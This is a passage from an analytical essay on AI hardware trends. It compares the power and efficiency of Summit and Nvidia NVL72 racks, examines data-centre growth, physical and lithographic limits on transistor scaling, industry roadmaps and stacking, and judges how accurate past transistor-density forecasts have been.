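| Peak 16-bit rate per rack | 13.5 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s | 13.3 |
| Power per rack | 59 kW | 130 kW | 2.2 |
| Operations per joule | 2.3 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 6.1 |
| Power for 10^18 operations per second | 4.4 MW | 0.72 MW | 1/6.1 |
| Racks for 10^18 operations per second | 74 | 5.6 | 1/13.3 |

The number of racks fell 13-fold but the power fell only sixfold, because each rack in the newer machine draws 2.2 times as much power. Higher power per rack saves floor space in the computer hall, but it doesn't reduce the number of transformers, backup generators or chillers needed outside it. With Epoch AI's factors for the switches between racks, cooling and conversion losses, the newer machine would need about 1.15 MW in total.

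Limits on power and cooling in an ordinary building can cancel much of the saving in racks. Standard CPU racks draw 5–15 kW, according to *1,000 homes of power in a filing cabinet* (Long, 2025), an article for the Goldman Sachs Global Institute. If a hall can supply and cool only 15 kW per rack, 0.72 MW of computing equipment needs 48 racks instead of six, even if each operation uses no more energy.

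Rack power is also evidence that Dennard scaling has ended, although the comparison is rough because rack power includes more than the GPUs. A Summit rack draws 0.67 W per square millimetre of GPU silicon and an NVL72 rack draws 1.13 W, a 1.7-fold increase. Transistor density rose fivefold between the two generations. Power per square millimetre would have stayed constant under Dennard scaling, and would have risen 2.2-fold if voltage and clock speed had been fixed.

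It is hard to remove this much heat with air. Summit was already cooled with water, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory says Summit's cooling system pumped more than 4,000 gallons (15,000 litres) a minute. Supermicro offers a 250 kW coolant distribution unit for its NVL72 racks, which is about enough for two racks. Buyers without a water supply can instead use a unit that transfers heat from the liquid to the air in the room, but that heat must then be removed from the room.

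Long explains that Nvidia accepts these difficulties because packing GPUs closely together lets them use more of their peak speed. Processors running a large model constantly exchange data and sit idle while they wait for it, and shorter distances allow faster connections. The gain comes from denser racks and doesn't require smaller transistors.

Long describes a rack called Kyber, which Nvidia plans for 2027, with 576 GPUs and a power draw of 600 kW. He counts each die as a GPU, so the NVL72 has 144 on the same basis. Kyber would hold four times as many dies, while power per die would rise only about 15%, from 0.90 to 1.04 kW. Andy Sun, who compiled Nvidia's announced specifications on a personal web page, lists 5,000 PFLOP/s for Kyber at 8 bits. The NVL72 reaches 360 PFLOP/s in that format. If the plans hold, one Kyber rack would do the work of 14 of today's racks. More of that gain would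 come from higher power per rack (a factor of 4.6) than from more operations per joule (a factor of 3.0).

### Goldman Sachs's comparison with Summit

Long claims that an NVL72 rack "delivers 5 times the computation power" of Summit at 1/300 of its size. The size ratio is consistent with Summit's 314 racks, but the factor of five is right only if the two machines are compared using different kinds of arithmetic.

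Summit's usual rating of 200 PFLOP/s is for 64-bit numbers. For 16-bit numbers, *Summit Architecture Overview* (Papatheodore, 2019) gives 3,300 PFLOP/s. WikiChip gives 3,456 PFLOP/s because it counts each V100 at 125 trillion operations per second instead of about 120 trillion.

Long cites Nvidia's page for the GB300 NVL72, an improved version of the rack. The page lists 1,080 PFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers without sparsity, which is 5.4 times Summit's 64-bit rate. Long's factor of five almost certainly comes from this ratio, though he doesn't show his calculation. The same page lists 360 PFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. According to a footnote in OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's copy of the specifications, that figure assumes sparsity, so the rate without it is 180 PFLOP/s. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists 2,500 trillion operations per second for each GB200 GPU without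 sparsity, which also comes to 180 PFLOP/s per rack.

| Comparison | Summit (PFLOP/s) | One NVL72 rack (PFLOP/s) | Racks needed to match Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit on GB300, 64-bit on Summit | 200 | 1,080 | 0.2 |
| 4-bit on GB300, 16-bit on Summit | 3,456 | 1,080 | 3.2 |
| 16-bit on both | 3,456 | 180 | 19 |
| 64-bit on both (GB200) | 200 | 2.9 | 69 |
| 64-bit on both (GB300) | 200 | 0.1 | 2,000 |

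At 16 bits, one GB300 rack has about 5% of Summit's speed, not the claimed 500%. The claim fails even if each machine uses its fastest format, as in the second row. Matching Summit at 64 bits would take far more GB300 racks than Summit had, because Nvidia removed most of the circuits for that format. Nvidia rates the older GB200 rack 29 times higher than the GB300 at 64 bits.

The 16-bit row is the fairest comparison for AI training. Going from Summit's 256 compute racks to 19 is a 13-fold reduction in about six years, or a halving every 1.6 years. This comparison doesn't use Summit's full total of 314 racks because the new racks would also need separate storage and switches. If a developer can train well with 8-bit numbers, which don't speed up the V100's tensor cores, ten racks would be enough.

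The 13-fold reduction in the number of racks combines a factor of 5.0 from transistor density, 2.0 from more operations per transistor and 1.3 from more GPU silicon per rack. Density therefore accounts for more than half of the reduction on a logarithmic scale. The area of GPU silicon fell tenfold, from 22.5 to about 2.2 m², which in this case was slightly less than the reduction in racks.

Memory per rack has grown less than arithmetic performance per rack. Summit's GPUs had 442 TB of high-bandwidth memory, based on the 96 GB per server that Papatheodore lists, and a GB200 rack has 13.4 TB. Matching Summit's memory capacity would take 33 GB200 racks, and matching its memory bandwidth would take 43, because each of the 27,648 V100s could read 0.9 TB per second and a GB200 rack can read 576 TB per second. For a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory, the number of racks would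 therefore fall only sixfold, less than half the reduction for arithmetic.

Long also says that today's systems deliver 500 times more computation per watt than Summit. That figure has the same flaw. Summit used 13 MW, about 100 times as much power as an NVL72 rack, and multiplying that ratio by the mistaken factor of five gives 500. With 16-bit rates for both, the gain is about 5.2-fold. The rack-level figures in the earlier table give a 6.1-fold gain, partly because Summit's racks seldom all drew their maximum power at once.

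### Trends in energy efficiency

The sixfold gain since Summit is part of a much longer trend. In 2010, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, a pattern known as Koomey's law. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Over a decade, the first rate gives an 83-fold improvement and the second about 14-fold.

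The end of Dennard scaling explains much of the slowdown. The energy to switch a transistor once is proportional to capacitance × voltage². When capacitance and voltage both fell by a factor of k, that energy fell by a factor of k³, so each doubling of density brought 1.5 doublings of efficiency. With the voltage fixed, the energy falls only by a factor of k, and each doubling of density brings half a doubling of efficiency.

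The density of Intel's processors doubled every 2.2 years between 1989 and 2012. At that pace, shrinking transistors would double efficiency every 1.5 years if voltage fell too and every 4.4 years if it did not. The first figure is close to Koomey's original rate, although the match is partly coincidence because his data go back to vacuum tubes. The doubling time for efficiency after 2000 lies between the two figures because voltages still fell a little and designers found ways to do the same work with less switching.

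Epoch AI's overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*, gives two inconsistent rates of improvement in chip efficiency. It states that leading chips become roughly 40% more efficient each year, "doubling in efficiency approximately every 2.7 years". At 40% a year, efficiency doubles in 2.1 years, whereas doubling every 2.7 years requires a gain of only 29% a year. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 29-fold gain and the second a 13-fold gain.

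The 40% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which also gives a doubling time of two years. Those two numbers are consistent, so the error is in the overview, which may combine an old growth rate with a newer doubling time. The overview's example supports the slower rate. Epoch AI says the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies a doubling every 2.5 years.

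Other comparisons also fall mostly below 40%:

| Comparison | Growth per year | Doubling period |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chips, Epoch AI (2024) | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Summit rack to GB200 NVL72 rack, 2018–2024 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years |
| A100 to B200, 2020–2024 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Leading chips, doubling time in Epoch AI's overview | 29% | 2.7 years |
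| H100 to GB200, 2022–2024 | 22% | 3.5 years |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second per watt for the H100. For the GB200, SemiAnalysis gives 2,500 trillion operations per second at 1,200 W, or 2.1 × 10^12 per watt. Meta's MTIA, which Epoch AI lists in its 2024 article, had already reached the same efficiency. Two chips released two years apart are too few to establish a slowdown, but a forecaster who assumes 40% a year is using the highest rate in the table.

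Each of these rates either is for peak speed at 16 bits or has no stated number format. Switching to shorter number formats raises operations per joule further. The slower rates are safer for a forecast that keeps the format fixed.

The building offers less room for improvement. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes that better cooling and power conversion raised efficiency by less than 5% a year, because good data centres already pass most of their power to the computers. Even if a site now loses as much power as Epoch AI assumes, eliminating those losses could cut its total power use by at most 29%, and only once.

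### The growth of the largest machines

Machines of a given speed have become smaller as efficiency has improved, but the biggest machines have grown. Before Oak Ridge built Summit, for example, Oak Ridge Today (2017) reported that it would be 5–10 times faster than its predecessor, Titan, with about a quarter as many servers, but would take up about 60% more floor space.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Their 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, their power use 2.0-fold and their speed per watt 1.34-fold. At that rate, a machine of constant speed would have needed 25% less power each year, but the leading machines needed twice as much because companies bought more chips and each chip drew more power.

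The fastest system rose from Summit's 13 MW in 2019 to an estimated 300 MW for Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, in March 2025. Colossus was 58 times as fast and used 23 times as much power, so its efficiency was only 2.5 times Summit's, which is growth of 16% a year. One reason is that power per GPU, including the rest of the site, more than tripled from 470 W to 1,500 W. The comparison may also be harsh on Colossus, since its power is an estimate that includes allowances for cooling and other equipment. The trend across all 57 systems is a better guide than the two record holders. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit's 16-bit speed as 3.5 × 10^19, ten times too high. With that number, Colossus would be only six times as fast, whereas the paper's main text correctly says over 50.)

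Growth in power has not slowed in more recent data. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures cover only computing equipment. Adding the 20% that Epoch AI usually allows for cooling and losses at Amazon's sites brings New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW, four times the capacity of Colossus 20 months earlier.

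That is a doubling roughly every ten months, the same rate Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports for the record since mid-2024. Epoch AI infers many of its estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment, and it expects about 80% of all its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would change the doubling time by a few months but could not turn the growth into a decline.

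The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled faster, every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s that month to 760,000 in May 2026. Together, the two doubling times imply that computation per watt grew about 43% a year, slightly faster than any rate in the table above. This figure is rough because it combines two separate trends over only two years.

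Developers plan to keep building larger sites. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of electrical power for computing in 2028, or about 2.7–3.2 GW with cooling and losses. Extending the yearly doubling in power from Colossus gives 2.8 GW for the same date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine will need 9 GW in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and predicts that power will be the main obstacle. According to Epoch AI (2025), the largest campuses will soon cover an area a fifth of the size of Manhattan, although they contain a lot besides computers.

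However, Epoch AI points out that a data centre may run many jobs at once or divide its processors among several users. In the data of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs needed, not counting the experiments before each run. Unless a run spans several sites, the size of the largest site is therefore an upper bound on the run's hardware, and often well above the amount actually used.

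Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, goes further and argues that better models no longer require ever larger machines. Glenn Lockwood worked on training systems at Microsoft before joining the storage company VAST. He says that OpenAI trained a very large model on a huge new Microsoft supercomputer, released the model in February 2025 and withdrew it within months. He infers that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, which was more successful, on a smaller, older machine. He also cites data from a couple of dozen recent training runs, in which developers trained medium-sized models for hours or days rather than huge models for months. In his view, companies are finishing their giant sites mostly because they planned them years ago.

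Lockwood's evidence is thin in places. OpenAI has not said what hardware it used for the reasoning model, and he calls his own account partly "editorialization". The couple of dozen runs he considers may not include the largest ones. He also notes that a run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs can finish in about three days on 100,000, which lets developers discover a failed design much sooner. This would give them a reason to use more hardware at once even if the total computation per model stopped growing.

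Developers may also spread one run over several sites. Epoch AI has described a hypothetical 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. If the largest runs were spread this way, the largest training machine would be bigger than any single building and would not appear in rankings of individual sites.

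## Physical limits and industry roadmaps

Transistors are still much larger than atoms, but shrinking them further brings less benefit and costs more. Industry planners expect the spacing of gates and wires to almost stop shrinking by the early 2030s, and they count on stacking transistors for most of the growth in density after that. Stacking fits more transistors onto each square millimetre of chip but adds no surface for removing their heat.

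### Leakage and variation between transistors

A transistor has to block current when it is off. An electron can sometimes cross a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, an effect called quantum tunnelling. For a simple barrier, the probability is roughly:

P ≈ e^(−2d√(2mφ)/ħ)

Here d is the barrier's thickness, φ is its height above the electron's energy, m is the electron's effective mass in the material, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If φ is one electronvolt and m is the mass of a free electron, thinning the barrier by 0.1 nm makes tunnelling almost three times as likely.

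Electrons can tunnel through the insulation under a transistor's gate if it is too thin, or along the channel that the gate controls if the channel is too short. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* lists published estimates of both limits. An insulating layer of silicon oxide must be at least 1.3 nm thick, with 0.7 nm for a perfect layer and 0.6 nm for roughness. Manufacturers avoided this limit by switching to materials that give the gate the same control through a thicker layer. For the channel, one estimate puts the shortest practical silicon gate at about 3 nm.

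Gates are still several times longer than that because another problem arises first. When the two ends of a channel are close together, the voltage at one end weakens the gate's control, and current leaks over the barrier. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, a 2017 news report, quotes an industry white paper's forecast that channels would stop shrinking at around 12 nm for this reason. (CMOS is the standard way to build logic from two complementary types of transistor.) Surrounding the channel with the gate improves control, which is one reason manufacturers moved from fins to gate-all-around transistors.

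Small transistors also differ more from one another, which is a problem because a large processor needs billions of transistors to behave almost identically. A silicon sphere 1 nm across contains only 26 atoms, according to IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023). If a feature contains an average of N randomly placed atoms of a given kind, the actual number typically differs from that average by a fraction of 1/√N, which is 1% for 10,000 atoms and 10% for 100.

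The limits of 1.3 nm for insulation and 3 nm for gate length apply to silicon transistors. Researchers have built a transistor with a channel under 1 nm long made of molybdenum disulphide, a material that forms sheets a few atoms thick. A different material can therefore allow smaller transistors before tunnelling becomes a problem, but any electronic switch leaks if its barriers are thin enough, and devices become irregular at a small enough scale because they are made of atoms.

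Thermodynamics sets a more general limit. Any device that erases a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 uses roughly 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase over 200 million bits at the limit, which is far more than one operation erases. Jones notes on Soft Machines that CMOS still uses several orders of magnitude more energy than this theoretical minimum, so the Landauer limit can't explain the present slowdown.

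### Wire resistance and the resolution of lithography

Wires may obstruct further shrinking as much as transistors do. Kwon, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical In-Line OCD Metrology for CFET Manufacturing*, name metal resistance as one of the effects that limit gate length, density and metal pitch. The resistance of a wire is:

Resistance = resistivity × length / (width × height)

If engineers shrink all three dimensions of a wire by a factor of k, its resistance rises by a factor of k. If the wire must still cross the whole chip, its length stays the same and its resistance rises by a factor of k². Resistivity also goes up in very narrow wires, because electrons collide more often with the surfaces and the boundaries between crystals. Higher resistance delays signals and wastes power.

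Copper wires also need a lining that takes up part of their width. Wccftech reports a roadmap in which metal pitch falls from 24–26 nm today to 20–22 nm in 2028, after which manufacturers change how they make the wires. New metals can help, but any computer that sends electrical signals through ordinary metal wires faces the same trade-off, whatever its switches are made of.

Manufacturers must also be able to print the pattern. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is:

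Half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ depends on the printing process. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With k₁ at about 0.32, an aperture of 0.33 gives a half-pitch of 13 nm, and the newer "high-NA" aperture of 0.55 gives 8 nm. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* reports the same resolutions. Semiconductor Engineering's *High-NA Lithography Starting To Take Shape* reports a similar improvement in full pitch, from 26–30 nm to 16 nm.

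Optical resolution is not a firm limit, because manufacturers can print a finer pattern in several steps. In its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Lithography* (2022), IEEE did not expect resolution to become a key challenge until 2028 or 2031.

Random defects are harder to avoid in smaller features because EUV light arrives as individual photons, and a small feature may receive too few to form properly. Shrinking a feature's width and length by 20% reduces its area by 36%, so manufacturers need a light dose about 1.6 times as high to keep the number of photons per feature constant. A higher dose requires a longer exposure or a more powerful light source.

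High-NA machines can print an area of at most 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², in one exposure, half the present limit. The main dies of Nvidia's largest processors are nearly twice the size of the high-NA field. To make such a processor with high-NA lithography, a manufacturer would have to join two exposures precisely, use larger masks or divide the processor into smaller dies.

### The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems

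IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which sets out what chips will need over the next 15 years. The figures below come from the lithography chapter of the 2022 edition, and IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) kept them unchanged. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* also lists a 2024 edition and a 2025 update. A tier is a layer of transistors stacked above or below another.

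| Year | Node name | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Tiers | Transistors per floor area (2022 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 nm | 48 | 24 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 2.1 nm | 45 | 20 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 1.5 nm | 42 | 16 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2031 | 1.0 nm | 40 | 16 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 2034 | 0.7 nm | 38 | 16 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 2037 | 0.5 nm | 38 | 16 | 6 | 11.4 |

(The last column is calculated by dividing the number of tiers by the product of the two pitches. It assumes that every tier is equally full and leaves out savings from better cell layouts.)

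On this plan, smaller spacing increases density 1.7-fold between 2022 and 2028, a doubling time of 7.7 years, but adds only another 10% between 2028 and 2037. Stacking multiplies density by a further six in that second period, so the number of transistors per unit of chip area would double every 3.3 years. That is faster than TSMC's logic density has grown since 2020, but it depends on a technology that nobody yet uses to mass-produce logic.

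The roadmap begins with gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC already uses in its N2 process. According to Soft Machines, the roadmap's 2023 version includes one more generation of them before manufacturers start stacking transistors in pairs in 2031. After that, further growth in density comes from adding tiers of circuits.

The schedule for reducing wire spacing has already slipped. In the 2022 edition, metal pitch was to shrink to 20 nm in 2025 and 16 nm (an 8 nm half-pitch) in 2028. On the newer roadmap in Wccftech's report, it is still 24–26 nm and falls to 20–22 nm in 2028. The pitch planned for 2025 would therefore arrive about three years late, and an 8 nm half-pitch would come some time after 2028.

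Plans at imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the major chipmakers, have moved in the same direction. *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, an undated slide deck by Samavedam, gives a metal pitch of 20–22 nm for the 2 nm node and 17–19 nm for the next node, A14. Wccftech gives 20–22 nm for A14, so the pitch once planned for the 2 nm node is now planned for A14. Tom's Hardware reports that in imec's 2026 roadmap, gate pitch stops shrinking in 2030, at the A10 node, although node names continue down to "0.3 nm" in 2038.

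The 2017 white paper shows how uncertain such end points are. It forecast that gate pitch would reach 24 nm, much smaller than the 38 nm at which the 2022 edition levels off, and that shrinking would end around 2024. A gate pitch has to fit a gate, an electrical contact and the insulation on either side of the gate. The white paper's 12 nm gate and 11 nm contact already take up 23 of those 24 nm. If the insulation were 6 nm thick on each side, for example, the pitch would be 35 nm, close to the 2022 figure.

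### Backside power

Chipmakers can also raise density by moving the power wires out of the layers above the transistors, where conventional chips also run the signal wires. Power wires have to be wide to keep their resistance low, so they take up space in every row of cells and get in the way of signal wires. Where signal wires are too crowded, designers must leave gaps between cells.

To make a chip with backside power, the manufacturer thins the silicon and puts the power wires underneath, with vertical connections up to the transistors. The rows of cells can then be shorter, or the cells closer together, without changing the spacing of the gates or the finest wires. Ann Kelleher of Intel expected this to increase the use of chip area by 10%, according to SPIE's *Chip manufacturers discuss advanced lithography challenges and solutions*. TSMC claims a density gain of up to 1.10 times for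 A16, its first process with backside power.

This gain can happen only once, since designers can't move the same wires out of the way again. Thinner silicon also spreads heat less well, so hot spots on the chip may worsen.

### Stacked transistors and stacked dies

CMOS logic uses two types of transistor, which switch on at opposite gate voltages and normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) places one directly above the other, so the pair covers about the area of a single transistor. According to Soft Machines, this essentially doubles transistor density. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC has built an inverter, one of the simplest logic circuits, from stacked transistors with a gate pitch of 48 nm. That is only slightly smaller than the 51 nm pitch of its N5 process, which TSMC put into production in 2020.

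IBM announced a stacked design called "0.7 nm" in 2026. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* gives a density of 666 MTr/mm², calculated from IBM's statement that 100 billion transistors would fit on an area the size of a fingernail. IBM had claimed half as many for its own 2 nm process, and this doubling is about what two layers should provide. IBM also claims 40% "scaling" for SRAM. If that means cells 40% smaller, SRAM would become 1.7 times as dense, a far larger gain than TSMC achieved between N5 and N2. These claims are for a research design, and a working processor would probably be less dense.

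SemiWiki published a forecast that stacked transistors will reach production around 2029. In *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs*, LaPedus (2024) expects them in 2031 or later and warns that they may never appear. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the imec roadmap, today's gate-all-around transistors will last another seven years, which suggests that stacked transistors will replace them in about 2033.

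imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* says that the later A5 node will require an insulating wall shared by neighbouring transistors, which lets them sit closer together, and that A3 will also need a modified gate.

Heat is the main difficulty for AI processors:

Heat per mm² of floor = number of tiers × transistors per mm² in each tier × average power per transistor

Doubling the number of tiers doubles the heat unless each transistor uses half as much power, and the heat still has to leave through the same top and bottom surfaces. Blackwell gives off about 0.75 W per square millimetre, assuming 1,200 W from 1,600 mm² of silicon. Six such tiers would give off 4.5 W per square millimetre. Cutting the clock speed to a sixth would offset the extra heat, but the six tiers would then do no more computation than one tier at full speed.

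Stacking memory adds less heat than stacking logic, because most memory cells are idle at any moment. Putting SRAM under logic could reduce the chip's footprint with only a modest increase in heat. The shorter connections would also reduce the energy needed to move data.

Stacking also makes defects more costly. If defects occur at random, the share of dies that work is:

Yield = e^(−number of critical layers × defects per mm² in each layer × die area)

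If 80% of dies work, doubling the number of critical layers, with everything else unchanged, reduces that share to 64%. IEEE's 2023 lithography update estimated that defects per EUV layer would have to fall roughly tenfold at each new node once manufacturers start stacking, compared with a usual improvement of 20% or less.

Manufacturers can avoid part of this problem by making dies separately, testing them and bonding only the good ones, as they already do with the DRAM dies in high-bandwidth memory. Bonded dies take up less floor area but use just as much silicon.

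### Epoch AI's 2022 model

In 2022, Epoch AI published a model that used physical limits to forecast GPU performance, defined as peak speed on 32-bit numbers without tensor cores. The model was based on data from 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

Epoch AI began with 21 possible explanatory variables and kept two, process size and the number of cores, because adding others complicated the model without improving it enough. The fitted relationship is:

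log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(number of cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Doubling the number of cores raises performance by 89% in this formula, while halving the process size at a fixed number of cores raises it by 32%. The two variables together explain 95.0% of the variation in the logarithm of performance. The number of cores alone explains 93.6%, so process size adds little directly. It matters mainly because smaller transistors leave room for more cores.

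The forecast then extends the past trends until they reach two limits:

- Process size shrinks until it reaches a physical limit. Epoch AI was unsure where that was and drew values from a distribution with a near-hard floor at 0.7 nm, a median of 1.5 nm and most of its probability below 3 nm.
- The number of cores keeps rising after that, as designers make each core from fewer transistors. It stops when cores can't get any simpler, at a median of about 1.35 million transistors each.

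Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations with different limits and growth rates for the leading GPUs. In the median results, transistors stopped shrinking in 2030 and performance stopped rising in 2033. Across all the simulations, performance plateaued between 2027 and 2035, at 100–1,000 TFLOP/s.

The model's biggest weakness is that it takes "process size" from the number in a node's name. Epoch AI acknowledged this but argued that the names had tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor closely enough. However, the names are a poor basis for a physical limit. TSMC sells a "2 nm" process, which is inside the range where the model predicts shrinking will end, but its gates and wires are tens of nanometres apart. IBM has already used the name "0.7 nm" for a design that gets its density from stacking, which the model excludes.

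The 0.7 nm lower limit also comes from a single part of a transistor, the fin of a 2020 prototype. That fin was a sheet of molybdenum disulphide, whereas Epoch AI's other estimates concern gate lengths and insulation in silicon devices. Density depends on the distance between transistors, which none of these limits determines on its own.

Epoch AI also makes a smaller error in its treatment of die size. It says that process size halves every 4.76 years and its square every 3.23 years, but the square must halve in half the time, or every 2.38 years. Epoch AI used the 3.23-year figure to argue that cores were multiplying faster than transistors were shrinking, and that core counts therefore already reflected the growth of dies. The number of cores doubles every 2.70 years, which is faster than the 3.23-year figure but slower than the corrected one.

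Later GPUs have reached the bottom of the predicted range. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 66 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers without tensor cores, Blackwell at about 80 and Rubin (2026) at about 130. Performance therefore took about four years to double after the H100, compared with 2.69 years in Epoch AI's trend for leading GPUs.

Rubin also has two main dies, while the model assumed that GPUs would stay about the same size. Performance in 32-bit arithmetic has not grown per main die since 2022, but this apparent early plateau is weak evidence for the physical limits in the model. Transistor density roughly doubled over the same period, and the estimated 16-bit rate with tensor cores rose about fourfold per package. Nvidia used the extra transistors for tensor cores instead of ordinary cores. The model therefore gives little information about the hardware needed for AI training.

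### Cost per transistor

Manufacturers may stop raising density because it no longer pays, long before physics prevents them from doing so. Leaving out design costs:

Cost per transistor = cost per mm² of working silicon / transistors per mm²

When density doubled at each node, manufacturers could spend much more on each wafer and still make transistors cheaper. If a wafer costs 30% more and density doubles, each transistor costs 35% less. TSMC's N2 increases whole-chip density by only about 15%, so a 15% rise in the cost of working silicon would cancel the saving.

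Many writers say that transistors stopped getting cheaper at the 28 nm node, around 2012. Handel Jones, who runs the consulting firm International Business Strategies, was an early source of this claim. By 2014, he was estimating that each logic gate would cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about wafer prices and the share of working dies, which manufacturers keep secret. The 20 nm node was also at a disadvantage because manufacturers had to print some layers in several steps but did not yet have the benefits of finFETs.

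Intel disagreed, and Bohr presented figures in which the cost per transistor kept falling at 14 nm and 10 nm because density rose faster than the cost per square millimetre. With a 2.7-fold gain in density, each transistor would be 44% cheaper even if silicon cost 50% more per square millimetre. Intel had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its 10 nm process then arrived years late. The industry white paper of 2017 also treated falling die costs as a continuing trend, likely to last until 2024.

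The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the cost per transistor stopped falling for every manufacturer at 28 nm. More likely, it fell more slowly after that node, and the result depended on the company and the product. Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* says that manufacturing costs are now "spiking, not falling" as processes approach single-digit nanometres, but these costs can rise even while each transistor gets cheaper.

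Several of the physical problems described above raise the cost of a wafer. Finer patterns need either more printing steps or EUV machines, which cost over $100 million each and which only ASML makes. IEEE's roadmap projects that the light dose will have to rise about threefold over four nodes. Stacking adds layers to print and inspect, so the extra transistors add much of the cost of making a second set.

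Density can keep rising for customers who value speed or energy savings enough to pay for it, while other customers stay on older processes. Chipmakers already combine newer and older processes within one package. They use the newest process for logic and put input, output and analog circuits, which hardly shrink, on separate, cheaper dies. A machine designed to minimise cost per operation may therefore contain more silicon than one built entirely with the densest process.

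## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasters who extended past growth in transistor density to 2025 could have come within about 10% of the outcome or missed it by a factor of more than 50, depending on which years they used. Predictions that density would soon stop growing have been wrong so far. Forecasts of slower growth have done better, though some put the slowdown too early.

### Projecting past densities to 2025

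A forecaster at the end of 2000 could have taken Intel's densest non-server processor from each year since 1971 and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the densities. That line predicts 24 MTr/mm² for 2025. Intel doesn't publish a comparable figure, but Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a 2025 phone chip, has a density of 190 MTr/mm² based on its reported transistor count and area, about eight times the prediction.

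The table repeats the exercise for other periods, skipping years without published figures.

| Chips used for the fit | Doubling period | Forecast for 2025 (MTr/mm²) | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–2000 | 3.1 years | 24 | 0.13 |
| 1992–2000 | 1.6 years | 11,000 | 58 |
| 1971–2010 | 2.6 years | 211 | 1.1 |
| 2001–2010 | 2.5 years | 364 | 1.9 |

(If the Snapdragon's separately reported density of 160 is right, each ratio is about a fifth higher.)

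The first two forecasts fail because density grew unusually fast in the late 1990s. Intel's densest chip of 2000, a Pentium III, was 2.8 times as dense as the long-run trend line implied, so the forecast based on that line started too low. A forecaster who used only data from the 1990s would have started at about the right level but assumed the fast growth would last another 25 years.

The line fitted up to 2010 did very well, partly by luck. For 2020 it gave 54 MTr/mm², but Apple's M1 computer chip had 134, about 2.5 times as much. Density then grew so slowly that the line had caught up by 2025. The outcome also comes from a different kind of chip, made by a different manufacturer, but this matters less because Nvidia's much larger Rubin processor has a similar estimated density.

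### Why a fitted line looks more certain than it is

A standard statistics package reports a range around each forecast that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. For 2025, the range is 5 to 112 MTr/mm² for the 1971–2000 line and about 720 to 170,000 MTr/mm² for the 1992–2000 line. The ranges don't overlap, and neither contains the actual density of 190 MTr/mm².

The ranges are too narrow because the usual method treats each chip's deviation from the trend line as independent of the others. Under that assumption, density should return to the same line after an unusually dense chip, even though a better manufacturing process stays in use and the next one builds on it.

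Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model in which such shocks are permanent. They studied the cost of technologies, but the same model can describe density:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is its average yearly growth and n(t) is that year's shock. The forecast starts from the latest observation and adds the estimated growth for each future year. It can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the forecaster has misestimated μ. If K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error is:

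Expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

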